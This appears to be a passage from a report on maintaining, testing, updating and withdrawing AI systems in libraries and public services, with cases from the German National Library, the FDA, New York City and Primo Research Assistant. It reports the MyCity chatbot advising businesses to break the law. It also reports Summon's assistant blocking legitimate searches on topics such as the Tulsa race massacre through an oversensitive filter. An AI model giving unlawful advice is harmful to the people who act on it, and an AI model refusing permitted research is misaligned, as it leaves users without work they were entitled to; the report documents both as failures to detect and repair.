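Staff estimate a and b from recent cases. In Kopanitsa's hospital study, the calibration slope of the system that predicted deterioration on wards fell to 0.71. With b = 0.71 and a = 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes about 83%, and one of 10% becomes about 17%. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it would have made the system's estimates more believable without reversing the fall in its AUC from 0.82 to 0.78. Reversing that fall would probably have taken retraining or better input data.

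Restoring an earlier version is the fastest way to undo a bad update, provided the institution has kept the old model with its settings, vocabulary and documents. The German National Library uses version control, software that stores every past state of a file, to reproduce its code, configuration and data. It has also built a partly automatic procedure for moving trained models into live use. In their study of 12 national libraries, Mergel and colleagues list moving models between development, test and live systems among the technical difficulties. An older version can also be out of date, for example if it lacks this year's headings.

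The best response often combines a quick repair with a slow one. A library could raise the threshold today and retrain the model next month. Some faults need no technical repair. If indexers accept bad suggestions because they have too little time, the library should change the workflow. The Norwegian Directorate of Health lists changes to workflows and training as possible corrective actions.

### How the German National Library retrains its models

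The German National Library routinely retrains its models on data that includes experts' corrections to sampled records, and it puts new models into use several times a year. An interviewee in Mergel, Kühler and colleagues (2026), *Automated Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library*, said that librarians use their evaluations of the results "to feed a cycle".

Corrected samples make up a small part of the training data. The 702 publications in the assessment described earlier equal about 0.3% of the roughly 218,000 German-language full texts the library can use to train descriptor models. Corrections can matter more in subjects with few examples. The training data for subject categories included 387,492 items on medicine but only 135 on "History of other regions", so adding 100 corrected records to that category would increase its examples by almost three-quarters. Poley and colleagues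 recommend that experts first index publications in subjects where the machine does badly, to create training material for later models. These records aren't a random sample, so the library still needs a separate random sample to measure quality.

Poley and colleagues report that the share of useful descriptors has risen since 2014 and the share of wrong ones has fallen. The cycle may have contributed, but the library also replaced its software in 2022, and nobody has separated the two effects.

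Skipping the experts and training new models on everything the old ones produced would be much cheaper, but it could add many errors to the training data. At the end of 2023 the library had about 322,000 German-language full texts with a subject category from a librarian, while its software had categorised about 1.66 million German-language digital publications. If the library trained on all of them, machine-made examples would outnumber the librarians' by about five to one. If a fifth of the machine's categories were wrong, as in the comparison with printed editions, about 330,000 examples would be wrong, which is more than all the librarians' examples.

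Scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training, but a model tends to make the same mistake on similar books. A new model trained on the old model's output would learn that mistake as if it were a rule. If the test data also came from the old model, the new one would score well for repeating its errors, and the library might not notice. The library therefore trains and tests only on publications that people have catalogued or corrected. Reviewers still miss some errors, but their work keeps the new model from learning mainly from the old one's output.

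### Testing an update on the same questions

Staff should test a repaired system or new model on the same questions as the version it would replace, then compare the two versions question by question. This is called *paired testing*.

Suppose the example library's assistant now answers 264 of its 300 reference questions correctly (88%), down from an original baseline of 276 (92%). An update brings it back to 276.

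| | Update right | Update wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 252 | 12 | 264 |
| Current version wrong | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The net gain is 12, but the update corrects 24 answers and spoils 12. The other 264 questions came out the same both times, so they don't help to show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 36 changed answers would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *exact sign test* gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction:

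p = 2 × (sum of C(36, k) for k from 0 to 12) / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.065

Here C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 36. A p-value of about 0.07 is slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. The update is probably better, but the evidence isn't strong. With 600 questions and the same proportions, p would be below 0.01.

Some of the changes may be noise. In the earlier example of an assistant with 48 unstable questions, two single runs of the same version would disagree on about 18 of them. If the library ran each version five times and took the majority answer, the number would fall to about nine.

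Someone also has to read the 12 newly wrong answers, whatever the p-value. If they are all slightly incomplete replies about parking, the library can install the update. If one tells a borrower that the library has cancelled a fine, the owner should hold the update back until staff have fixed that answer, even with a net gain of 50. The errors may also share a cause. If eight of the 12 concern the same branch, the update probably has trouble with that branch's page. Reviewers should check the reference set before rejecting an answer, because the update may be right and the stored answer out of date.

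### Approving updates in advance

Paired testing helps an institution decide on one update at a time. In the US, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a major change to an authorised medical device, which is a heavy burden for software that may need regular retraining. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the FDA review several specified updates at once and settle the rules for them before the manufacturer makes them.

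The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device. Once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on newer patients, provided the new version finds at least as many cases without more false alarms. The same plan wouldn't allow the manufacturer to start using the model on children. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

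The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, adding a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). The current version dates from August 2025. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues see this as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and think unidentified barriers remain.

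About three-quarters of the plans included a way for manufacturers to tell users about changes. Of these, 70% used revised labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct correspondence. More than half used at least two methods, but some hospitals may still learn of an update only if somebody rereads the instructions.

The rules are still developing, especially for generative AI, whose open-ended answers make it harder to specify every change in advance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them in use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Other countries may also adopt plans that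 specify changes in advance. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised a document on how to do so.

A library doesn't need anyone's permission to update its assistant, but it can use the same method. The example library's plan could let staff correct a fact on a source page after rerunning the questions that depend on it. New instructions or a new model would have to pass a paired test on the full reference set with no new severe errors. Any change to the assistant's purpose, such as letting it give legal advice, would go back to the committee. The library would write these conditions before anyone had spent weeks on an update and wanted to release it.

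### Correcting outputs that have already gone out

Repairing a system doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. In the example library, users asked 800 questions about forms each week, or 4,800 over the six weeks, and about 960 of the answers (20%) were wrong. The assistant would probably have got some of them wrong even without the outdated guide. At the 5% error rate it had for other questions, it would have given 240 wrong answers, so the guide accounts for roughly 720.

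The library can't trace all the wrong answers. It keeps each entry in its full log for only 30 days, so the log holds about 3,430 of the 4,800 answers, including some 690 of the wrong ones. The systems librarian can find most of those quickly by searching for answers that relied on last year's guide. But the log contains no names, so the library can contact only the few people who reported a problem and left an email address.

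For everyone else, the library has to publish a notice on the assistant's page, at the enquiry desk and, if possible, at the city's benefits office. It should be specific: "If you asked our assistant about housing benefit between 1 March and 11 April, please check the deadline." A hundred of the answers that relied on the old guide would show which forms and dates are affected, so reviewers don't have to read all 3,430 answers first. The library could also ask the benefits office to accept late applications from people the assistant misinformed.

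It makes sense to notify people when they could lose money, a right or their privacy because of an error and can still do something about it. A missed deadline may meet both conditions, while a wrong shelf number from last month meets neither. If the library announced every small error, people would soon stop reading the announcements, so a list of corrected faults is enough for small errors. When personal data have leaked, the law may require the library to inform people even if they can't do anything about it.

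Catalogue records are easier to correct because they stay where they are, but a wrong heading misleads readers until somebody changes it. If a model has given books about the Java programming language the heading for the island of Java, the library has to find every record that got that heading from the faulty model, run the repaired model on those books, and check a sample of the changes before writing them into the catalogue.

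This is possible only if the catalogue distinguishes machine-made headings from human ones. Otherwise an automatic correction could overwrite headings that librarians chose for books that really are about the island. Staff at the German National Library can tell which records a machine produced, which matters because the library's software had assigned subject categories to more than 6.3 million publications by the end of 2023. Other libraries import the German library's records, so a correction also has to reach their copies.

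Librarians haven't settled how detailed such labels should be. One of the German interviewees suggested "a kind of stamp, a watermark" for information generated by AI. Another question in the study of 12 national libraries is whether a record should state the machine's confidence, which would help a library decide which records to examine first. For corrections, the most useful details are the model version and the date, because they let a library distinguish a faulty model's headings from those of earlier models. The record should also show whether a person has checked the heading.

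### When to pause or withdraw a system

A system may need to be withdrawn because a fault takes too long to repair or because the system never becomes good enough. There is no accepted standard for when to withdraw a system, so the limits below are examples.

| Situation at the example library | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe error that could happen again | Pause the topic concerned, or the whole assistant if staff can't isolate the fault |
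| A leak of personal data | Pause the whole assistant |
| 33 or more errors in a random sample of 200 | Pause until staff have found the cause and tested a repair |
| No reviewer available for four weeks | Limit the assistant to simple topics, or pause it |
| The same severe fault returns after two repairs | Withdraw |
| Error rate still above 12% three months after the first attempt at repair | Withdraw |
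| The fallback serves people at least as well for the same money | Withdraw |

The committee should agree on the deadline for repairs before they begin. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a system can always argue that it needs only one more month. The ALA calls a considered decision to discontinue a product "an affirmative professional choice". Describing it this way may make it easier for staff to admit that a system isn't working.

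In medicine, serious faults can lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects a device or takes it off the market. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. An adopter should therefore set its criteria for pausing a system before it starts using the system.

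It also needs a working fallback. If the example library switches off its assistant and a quarter of the 4,000 weekly questions go to the enquiry desk, answering them at four minutes each will take about 67 staff hours a week. A plain web page with opening hours, fees and links to forms could reduce that. Pausing only the answers about forms would send far fewer people to the desk. Staff should test the fallback at least once a year by switching the assistant off for a morning and checking, for example, that someone answers the phone. They also need to remain able to answer the questions themselves.

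When an automatic cataloguing system is paused for repair, publications can wait in a queue. If the German National Library paused EMa for a week, about 25,000 digital publications would wait for a subject category, and the repaired system could process them later. A short pause is therefore much less disruptive for an indexing system than for a chatbot, whose users want an answer immediately.

Withdrawing a system permanently can take years. The German National Library and its supplier decided in 2018 to discontinue the library's first cataloguing software, and the replacement went live only in spring 2022. An institution that withdraws a system has to tell users where to go instead and have the supplier delete its data. It should also keep a record of the system's versions and known faults, because wrong headings may turn up in the catalogue years later.

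### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City left a chatbot online for almost two years after journalists showed that it was advising businesses to break the law. The city launched it in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners check regulations, as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. Kevin Kim, then the city's commissioner for small business services, referred on a panel to a lawsuit over wrong answers from an Air Canada chatbot. Kim said that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

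In 2024 reporters from The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. Severe errors were easy to find, and the reporters found them before the city acted. Because the reporters chose their questions, the tests don't measure how often ordinary users received wrong answers.

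Adams said that the city was identifying the problems and would fix them. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), officials then added a warning not to use the responses "as legal or professional advice", improved some answers, and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible", as NYU Tandon School of Engineering reported in *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

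Limiting the questions was a sensible way to reduce the harm. The warning protected people much less, because business owners used the chatbot to find out what the law required of them. It also came too late for anyone who had already acted on a wrong answer. Adams's argument that the chatbot would improve had some merit, since developers learn from real questions, but they could have kept learning in a closed test, with city staff asking the questions and checking the answers.

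Instead, the city widened the chatbot's scope in March 2025 to cover government services generally. In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing, the trial stage before full release, and still didn't give consistently accurate answers. The office that ran it disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, which concerned MyCity as a whole.

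In January 2026 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the news reports and had suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended" and a referral to the city's main website, NYC.gov. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the new administration has begun to adopt other uses of AI.

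New York City already ran websites with information for businesses before it launched the chatbot, so in spring 2024 it could have sent people to those sites instead at little cost. Under the example library's rules, the first confirmed case of illegal advice would have been enough to pause the chatbot, at least for questions about the law.

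## Looking after a system that a supplier controls

Most of the repairs described in the last section need access to the system's source documents, instructions or model. A library that buys a finished product may control none of these. It can still test the outputs, warn users about known faults, press the supplier for a correction and, if the product allows it, switch the AI off.

### Who can test, fix and switch off

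Some libraries run a model themselves, as the German National Library does with EMa. Others send questions to a supplier's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The example library's assistant uses an API. The library writes the instructions and source documents, and the supplier runs the model. When a library buys a product with a built-in AI feature, the supplier usually controls the instructions, the source documents and the model.

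| | Model the library runs | Model reached through an API | AI feature in a purchased product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Library, including each component | Library, but only the outputs | Library, often by hand |
| Keeping the same version | Library, for as long as it likes | Library, until the supplier retires the version | Supplier |
| Switching off | Library | Library | Library, if the supplier provides a switch |
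| Reading the logs | Library | Library, for the questions it sends | Supplier, which may share only usage counts |
| Correcting an error | Library | Library for documents and instructions, supplier for the model | Supplier |

An institution that uses an API can at least record what changed and when. Stanford University's *Release Notes* (2026) list the models available through the university's own gateway, with dates. The university added seven on 15 October 2026. If a service's errors suddenly rise, staff can check such a list for a change made that day.

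### Research assistants in library search

A discovery system is the search page that covers a library's catalogue, articles and databases. Suppliers are adding AI to these systems quickly. *AI Digest 7a* (2026), from the Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL), mentions new features from OCLC, Ex Libris and EBSCO.

Librarians have fairly often tested one of these features, Ex Libris's Primo Research Assistant. It went live in the discovery system Primo in September 2024, and a version for Ex Libris's other system, Summon, followed in March 2025. Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler (2025) report in *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant* that it handles more than 90,000 searches a week in over 600 institutions. That is about 150 a week for each institution, so an average library would need more than a week to collect a sample of 200 searches.

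Ex Libris's *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* explains how the tool works. A language model turns the user's question into a search query with several variations. The tool runs the query on Ex Libris's central index and reorders up to 30 of the results to find the best five. The model then writes an overview using only the abstracts of those five sources. The tool leaves out news, withdrawn papers and everything from certain providers, including Elsevier and JSTOR, so a good article may be missing even when the library subscribes to it.

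The feature is off until a library enables it, and staff can rewrite its labels, help text and disclaimer. The documentation doesn't describe a setting for choosing the model or keeping an old one. The usage reports count actions such as repeated searches and thumbs-down clicks, which can show that users are unhappy but not what the assistant told them.

Evaluations have reached different conclusions. In *Assessing the Quality of the Primo AI Research Assistant*, Goldman, Turnbow and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego tested the trial version with research questions that people had sent to the library about writing assignments. They ran each query five times, and the recommended sources could change from run to run. Relevance averaged 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant that two of the five sources were relevant and 2 meant that three or four were. Only 55%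 of the results passed, and the team advised against enabling the tool for this purpose in its current state.

The April 2025 slides list filtering by date and by type of material among the missing features. According to Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler, Ex Libris had added both filters that February. Part of the evaluation was therefore out of date by the time other libraries could read it.

Washington State University tested the assistant on 103 searches that had found nothing in its ordinary search system. *AI-Infused Discovery Environments* (Galbreath, England and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46.3% of the assistant's sources were relevant, compared with 45.6% for conventional search, and that the two returned mostly different titles. Librarians had written the conventional queries, as WSU Libraries explain, so the assistant did about as well as a librarian on questions where the original wording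 had failed. But failed searches aren't typical, and the assistant's overviews sometimes misrepresented how a source related to the topic. The university is now watching students and staff use the tool before it decides whether to adopt it.

San José State University enabled the assistant after a year of evaluation in which 78% of test participants approved of it (SJSU Library, 2025). When an Illinois library consortium asked people who had attended its webinar for their main conclusion, most of the 26 who replied thought the tool wasn't ready (CARLI, *Primo VE Research Assistant*). Neither result measures how often the assistant is wrong.

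Many evaluations are also small. IGeLU's *Implementation of Primo Research Assistant* (2025) describes a working group at one library whose members each asked at least five questions, covering general topics, local content and deliberately vague requests. That variety helps to find weaknesses, but if ten people asked five questions each and half the answers were good, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

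The universities in San Diego and San José may both have decided sensibly, because they tested the tool at different times and for somewhat different purposes. Another library can use their test methods but shouldn't rely on their scores.

### The searches that Summon blocked

Within a week of the Summon version's release, librarians noticed that it returned only an error message for "Tulsa race massacre", the 1921 attack by white mobs on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. In *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, Singley describes a test of other sensitive topics in March and April 2025, on a preview version that the library's users couldn't see. Thirteen more searches failed, including "Rwandan genocide", "lynching" and "covid data". The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show what share of such searches the tool blocked.

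Singley was almost certain that a student who got this message would change topic and probably tell nobody. The fault would then not show up in the usual feedback channels. A reviewer who judged only the assistant's answers would miss it too, so a review sample should include searches that ended in an error.

Ex Libris first replied that the cause was a safeguard at its AI service provider, which Primo and Summon didn't control. It suggested searching for "tulsa black wall street" instead. Librarians asked who the provider was, what its rules were and whether libraries could have local control, but Singley says they didn't get a full answer. A guide from Winona State University later identified the filter as Azure OpenAI's, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, so the search had been blocked by a supplier to the library's own supplier.

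*Guardrails for Responsible AI*, from Ex Libris's parent company Clarivate, gives a fuller explanation. Both the maker of a model and the cloud service that runs it can filter questions and answers. Clarivate admits its filter settings were sometimes too sensitive and says it has changed them. Searches on genocide and civil rights history now return results, while requests for instructions on building weapons remain blocked. Clarivate could evidently do more about the problem than Ex Libris's first reply suggested. When a supplier blames its own supplier, an adopter should ask which settings each company can change and who has asked for the change.

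In the meantime, libraries could help their users. Winona State published the fault as a known issue, and the University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* tells users what to try if the tool doesn't answer properly. A library could also edit the help text to say that an error doesn't mean a topic is unsuitable, and include a link to ordinary search and a librarian's contact details.

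### Supporting a tool that somebody else chose

Wu and Navarro (2026), in *Reflections on the Adoption and Integration of AI Tools in Academic Libraries*, describe librarians who have to explain and troubleshoot tools they didn't select. Both are early-career librarians at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona. They argue from experience rather than from a survey, so their paper can't show how common the problem is.

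Wu and Navarro argue that libraries put too much effort into rubrics, the scoring sheets for comparing products. A rubric works only if the supplier's information is accurate, the features are stable and the test resembles real use. In their experience, sales staff may be unable to answer technical questions, demonstrations show idealised results, and features change after launch without clear notice. A rubric also covers one product at a time, so it can leave out the combined work that several new AI features create for the same few people.

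They would rather have librarians and other affected staff watch a demonstration together, write down what they want changed, and ask the supplier for better information or a revised product. This works best before a purchase. If the feature appears in a product the library already pays for, the next good opportunity is when the subscription is renewed.

Wu and Navarro's criticism of rubrics is a little too harsh. The San Diego team used its rubric to show what Ex Libris should improve before the library enabled the tool, which is close to what Wu and Navarro recommend. Their advice to name someone who updates the guidance as tools change is also sound. Every built-in AI feature needs a system owner, even if the owner can only switch it off, warn users and complain to the supplier.

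### When the supplier changes the model

In 2023 *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that could not tell primes from composites would therefore have scored 100% if it called every number prime and 0% if it called none prime. In a revised test with as many composite numbers as primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

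The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this didn't show a loss of programming skill. But the formatting alone could stop an adopter's service if its software passes the model's output straight to another program.

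The models are long out of date, but both lessons still apply. A test set should include questions with different correct answers, or an assistant that always says "yes, you can renew it" may get full marks. Staff should also check the format of answers if other software depends on it.

Many suppliers let API users choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the supplier retires it, although the filters around it can still change. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft let Azure customers choose between automatic upgrades and staying on an old version, which stopped working on its retirement date. Suppliers revise such terms, so the system owner should record the current terms and the retirement date when adopting a model.

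Users of a built-in feature may learn of a new model only from the supplier's documentation. Winona State's library guide lists GPT-4o mini as the model behind the Research Assistant, but Ex Libris's documentation gives GPT-4.1 Mini. Ex Libris has apparently replaced the model, and the guide still describes the old one.

If a supplier announces a new model for the example library's assistant 60 days in advance, the library could take these steps:

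1. In the first week, the system owner asks the supplier what else will change, such as filters, prices or default settings.
2. The systems librarian runs the reference set five times on the old version and saves every answer. After the retirement date this will be impossible.
3. By the end of the third week, staff run the same questions on the new version and do the paired test from the last section. They also look for new refusals and changes in format.
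4. Reviewers read every answer that has become wrong. The systems librarian adjusts the instructions if necessary and repeats the test.
5. By the end of the sixth week, the owner decides whether to switch, leaving over two weeks to find another model or prepare the fallback.
6. After the switch, reviewers check twice as many live answers for a month.

To detect a change that the supplier doesn't announce, the library needs a test that is already running. The systems librarian could pick 30 questions that the assistant has always answered correctly and have a program ask them every morning. If the assistant still had a 1% chance of getting each question wrong on any given day, it would get three or more wrong by chance only about once in 300 days, so the library could treat three wrong answers as a sign that the system may have changed.

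1. Staff repeat the failed questions at once, in case the fault was temporary.
2. They check whether anyone at the library has changed a source page, an instruction or a setting.
3. They run the full reference set and compare the answers with the last saved ones.
4. They send the supplier examples with times, and ask other customers whether they see the same thing.
5. The owner limits or pauses the assistant if the new errors are severe, without waiting for the supplier's explanation.
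6. The owner records the date of the change and measures a new baseline if the new version stays.

Automatic daily tests may not be possible with Primo Research Assistant, which by default requires users to log in and limits daily searches. A librarian could instead ask the same ten questions each week. The answers will vary between runs, but the librarian could check that each search returns an answer, that the sources fit the topic, and that the overview agrees with the abstracts. The questions should include some of the topics that the filter once blocked.

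### How the German National Library lost its supplier

A supplier can also lose the people who understand its product. In 2009 the German National Library began PETRUS, a project to automate its cataloguing with software that an outside company developed for the library. The library kept asking for new functions. An interviewee told Mergel and colleagues that the company's original specialists gradually left for Silicon Valley, and that the library repeatedly had to explain its needs to new people.

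Development ended in 2018. Mergel and colleagues describe this as a joint decision in one place and as the company's own in another, and an interviewee said the work was no longer lucrative for the company. The library had no replacement ready and took about four years to recover from the loss, building EMa between 2019 and 2022.

Poley and colleagues write that the library wanted the new system to be modular, flexible and built with open-source tools, at a reasonable maintenance cost. In a modular system, staff can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Annif, for example, offers several indexing algorithms behind a common interface, so the library can try a new one without changing the connection to its catalogue. If the earlier code had been open source, someone else could have taken it over after the company's specialists left.

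This independence requires a lot of staff. The library had a section of about 30 people, but one interviewee thought it should have committed more staff, money and hardware. Specialists can also leave a library as easily as they can leave a company. Mergel and colleagues also found that some national libraries had money to build a prototype but not to launch and maintain the result. They recommend in-house skills, but also continued contact with large suppliers, because these drive much of the technical development.

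The German library could justify its own system because it handles enormous numbers of publications and needs a specialised German vocabulary. The example library has neither reason, and at its size it makes more sense to stay able to leave its supplier. It should keep its own copies of the source documents, instructions, reference set and judged samples. It could then test another supplier's model within weeks, even without anyone who could train one.

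### What to put in the contract

The law gives suppliers of ordinary library systems few duties (see the earlier section), so the contract has to cover most of what an adopter needs. The figures below are examples.

| Term | Purpose | What the example library might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | Gives staff time to test before users see the change | 60 days for a new model, filter or default setting, and same-day notice of emergency fixes |
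| Test access | Allows a comparison of old and new versions on the same questions | Both versions available for at least four weeks |
| Logs | Let reviewers draw random samples and trace wrong answers | Question, answer, sources and model version, kept for 30 days and not used for training |
| Error correction times | Keep known faults from staying open | Severe errors blocked within one working day and repaired within ten |
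| Off switch | Lets the owner stop harm without waiting for the supplier | Library staff can switch off the AI alone, and the rest of the product keeps working |
| Data return on exit | Makes it possible to change supplier and protects users | Logs, settings and feedback in an open format within 30 days, then written confirmation of deletion |

A supplier that buys its model from another company may not be able to promise 60 days' notice, but the contract can require it to immediately pass on any notice it receives. Correction times also need a realistic definition of "correct", because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never repeat a mistake. A supplier can, however, block a topic or remove an outdated source by a deadline.

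The contract should cover the price of AI features as well as the option to turn them off. American Libraries' *5 Questions to Ask Your Vendors about AI* (2026) warns that suppliers may make AI a compulsory part of a platform and then charge more for it. Many products the author already used had gained AI features at no extra cost, but few suppliers could say whether the features would stay free.

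If the example library could get only two of the six terms, it should choose the off switch and notice of change. Its staff can test a product by hand and collect users' reports without the supplier's help, but they can't stop a faulty feature that has no switch. Each term also needs a consequence for breaking it, such as a lower fee or the right to cancel, and the library has to be able to detect a breach, such as an update made without notice.

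### Bargaining and testing together

The ALA wants libraries to ask whether AI features are on by default, whether staff can disable them, whether the supplier trains models on library data, and what audit and exit rights the library has. It also says libraries should require an equivalent service without AI, or document that the supplier doesn't offer one and find alternatives. It wants people to still be able to search in ordinary ways, such as browsing by subject or looking up a known title. The ALA advises libraries to review AI search and recommendations at launch, after major supplier changes and on a regular schedule.

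Other demands go further. Suppliers should disclose their energy sources, water use and estimated carbon impact, and document the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The ALA advises against buying or renewing a tool if the supplier can't adequately document its labour practices. Primo Research Assistant already meets some of the simpler demands, since it is off by default and ordinary search remains available. But a company that rents a model from OpenAI may not know who labelled the model's training data. A library that applied the labour rule strictly might have to give up most such tools, though that would be a defensible choice.

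The numbers support the ALA's view that single libraries lack leverage. More than 600 institutions have the Research Assistant, so losing one would hardly matter to Ex Libris, but the library would face a major project to replace its whole discovery system. A consortium of 40 libraries would make up about 7% of those institutions, and it could negotiate one contract with the terms above and pay one lawyer to read it.

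The blocked searches are some evidence that shared complaints can work. Librarians compared failures on a mailing list and published them, and the filters eventually changed. Clarivate mentions customer feedback among its reasons for adjusting its controls, but other pressures may have contributed. Illinois's consortium told its members that they didn't have to accept an unsuitable tool and could keep asking for improvements. None of these cases shows that a consortium has obtained better contract terms for AI.

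There are more examples of shared testing. The UC SILS's *2024/2025 Primo Research Assistant Subgroup* page shows four University of California campuses collecting their findings in one document for other campuses. One of their test questions is about Aristotle's interpretation of a book by Heidegger, who was born more than 2,000 years after Aristotle died. A good assistant should point out the problem instead of inventing an answer. According to IGeLU's *The Pearl in the Shell* (2026), the Swiss Library Service Platform compared two AI tools with basic search on bias, authority, currency, relevance and availability, and the best choice depended on what a library valued. ELUNA's *Search Wars* (2026) reports that the Ask Anything tool might be better for a variety of materials and Primo Research Assistant for recent ones.

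Consortia can also help with supplier updates, because one person can read the supplier's notes carefully on behalf of dozens of libraries. The Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Custom Release Notes* explain new Primo releases to its members. For example, a note on changes to the Research Assistant covers whether they are on by default and what a library needs to do. The alliance also offers shared test accounts.

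If ten libraries use the same version and the same definition of an error, and each judges 20 randomly chosen searches, they can pool the results into a sample of 200. That sample would reveal a general decline that no member could detect from its own 20. Each member still has to test its local content. A bad update to a shared product also reaches every member at once, so each library should keep its own off switch, even when the consortium negotiates the contract.

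## What the work costs and how far it gets done

Checking the example library's assistant takes about 12 staff hours a week. Judging 200 randomly chosen answers at three minutes each takes 10 hours, and a second reviewer spends two more hours judging a fifth of them again. That is 624 hours a year, or about two-fifths of a full-time post. Five such tools would take 60 hours a week, or nearly two full-time posts after allowing for holidays.

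These hours cover only the random samples. Reading the 53 answers that users flag each week would take almost three more hours, and staff also have to run the reference set, update source pages and reply to complaints. If the library budgets only for the supplier's fee, staff have to take this time from other work, and checking is easy to postpone because nobody is waiting for it.

### Why small libraries pay more

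To get the same precision, a small library has to check nearly as many answers as a large one, because the precision of a sample hardly depends on the total number of answers. The table shows what this takes for libraries of three sizes, if an hour of staff time costs €40. The last column assumes, as before, that a quarter of the questions would otherwise go to the enquiry desk and take four minutes each.

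| Questions a week | Answers to check | Hours of review | Review cost per question | Desk hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 138 | 8.3 | €0.83 | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 12 | €0.12 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 210 | 12.6 | €0.001 | 6,667 |

The smallest library would spend more time checking its assistant than the assistant saves. Checking only 50 answers a week would take three hours, but the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. From one week's sample, the library could hardly tell an error rate of 8% from one of 14%. A plain web page with opening hours and links might serve its users better.

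Pooling samples, as the last section suggested, would reduce this work. Ten libraries with 400 questions each would need 83 hours a week to check the same assistant separately. Together they could judge one sample of 200 in 12 hours, or 72 minutes per library. If each then spent an hour testing answers about its own branches and services, the total would be 22 hours, about a quarter of the 83. They would also need someone to coordinate this, but a consortium that already negotiates their contracts may have such a person.

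### Money for prototypes, less for upkeep

Mergel and colleagues' study of 12 national libraries is the best account of how libraries fund this work. Ten of the libraries are in the European Union, and the other two are the Library of Congress and the British Library. The study draws on 90 interviews: 12 with executive directors of international library associations, 19 with other library experts, and 59 with national library staff in charge of implementing AI.

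The study doesn't count the libraries that had money for a prototype but not for upkeep, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the researchers chose national libraries because the first interviewees kept naming them as role models. If these libraries struggle to fund upkeep, ordinary libraries probably struggle at least as much.

The interviews also suggest why upkeep is neglected. Staff on one project had to clean datasets and match metadata, while the researchers working with them were under pressure to publish. One interviewee said you can't publish a paper on some of the "really boring stuff". Librarians elsewhere struggled to find time for AI alongside their daily work. Some feared that managers would use AI as an excuse to cut staff, though the study's researchers found no library that had replaced people with it. Mergel and colleagues recommend funding development, launch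 and continued use together. For a library, that would mean deciding who will pay for the reviewers' hours in a prototype's third year before approving it.

Participants in the NIST workshops described similar obstacles. Rao and colleagues quote one on the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", and others said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Monitoring is especially expensive when AI agents carry out long tasks or when a human has to be in the loop. Participants also mentioned the shortage of qualified experts, the work of training existing staff, and the months that can pass before a new employee starts.

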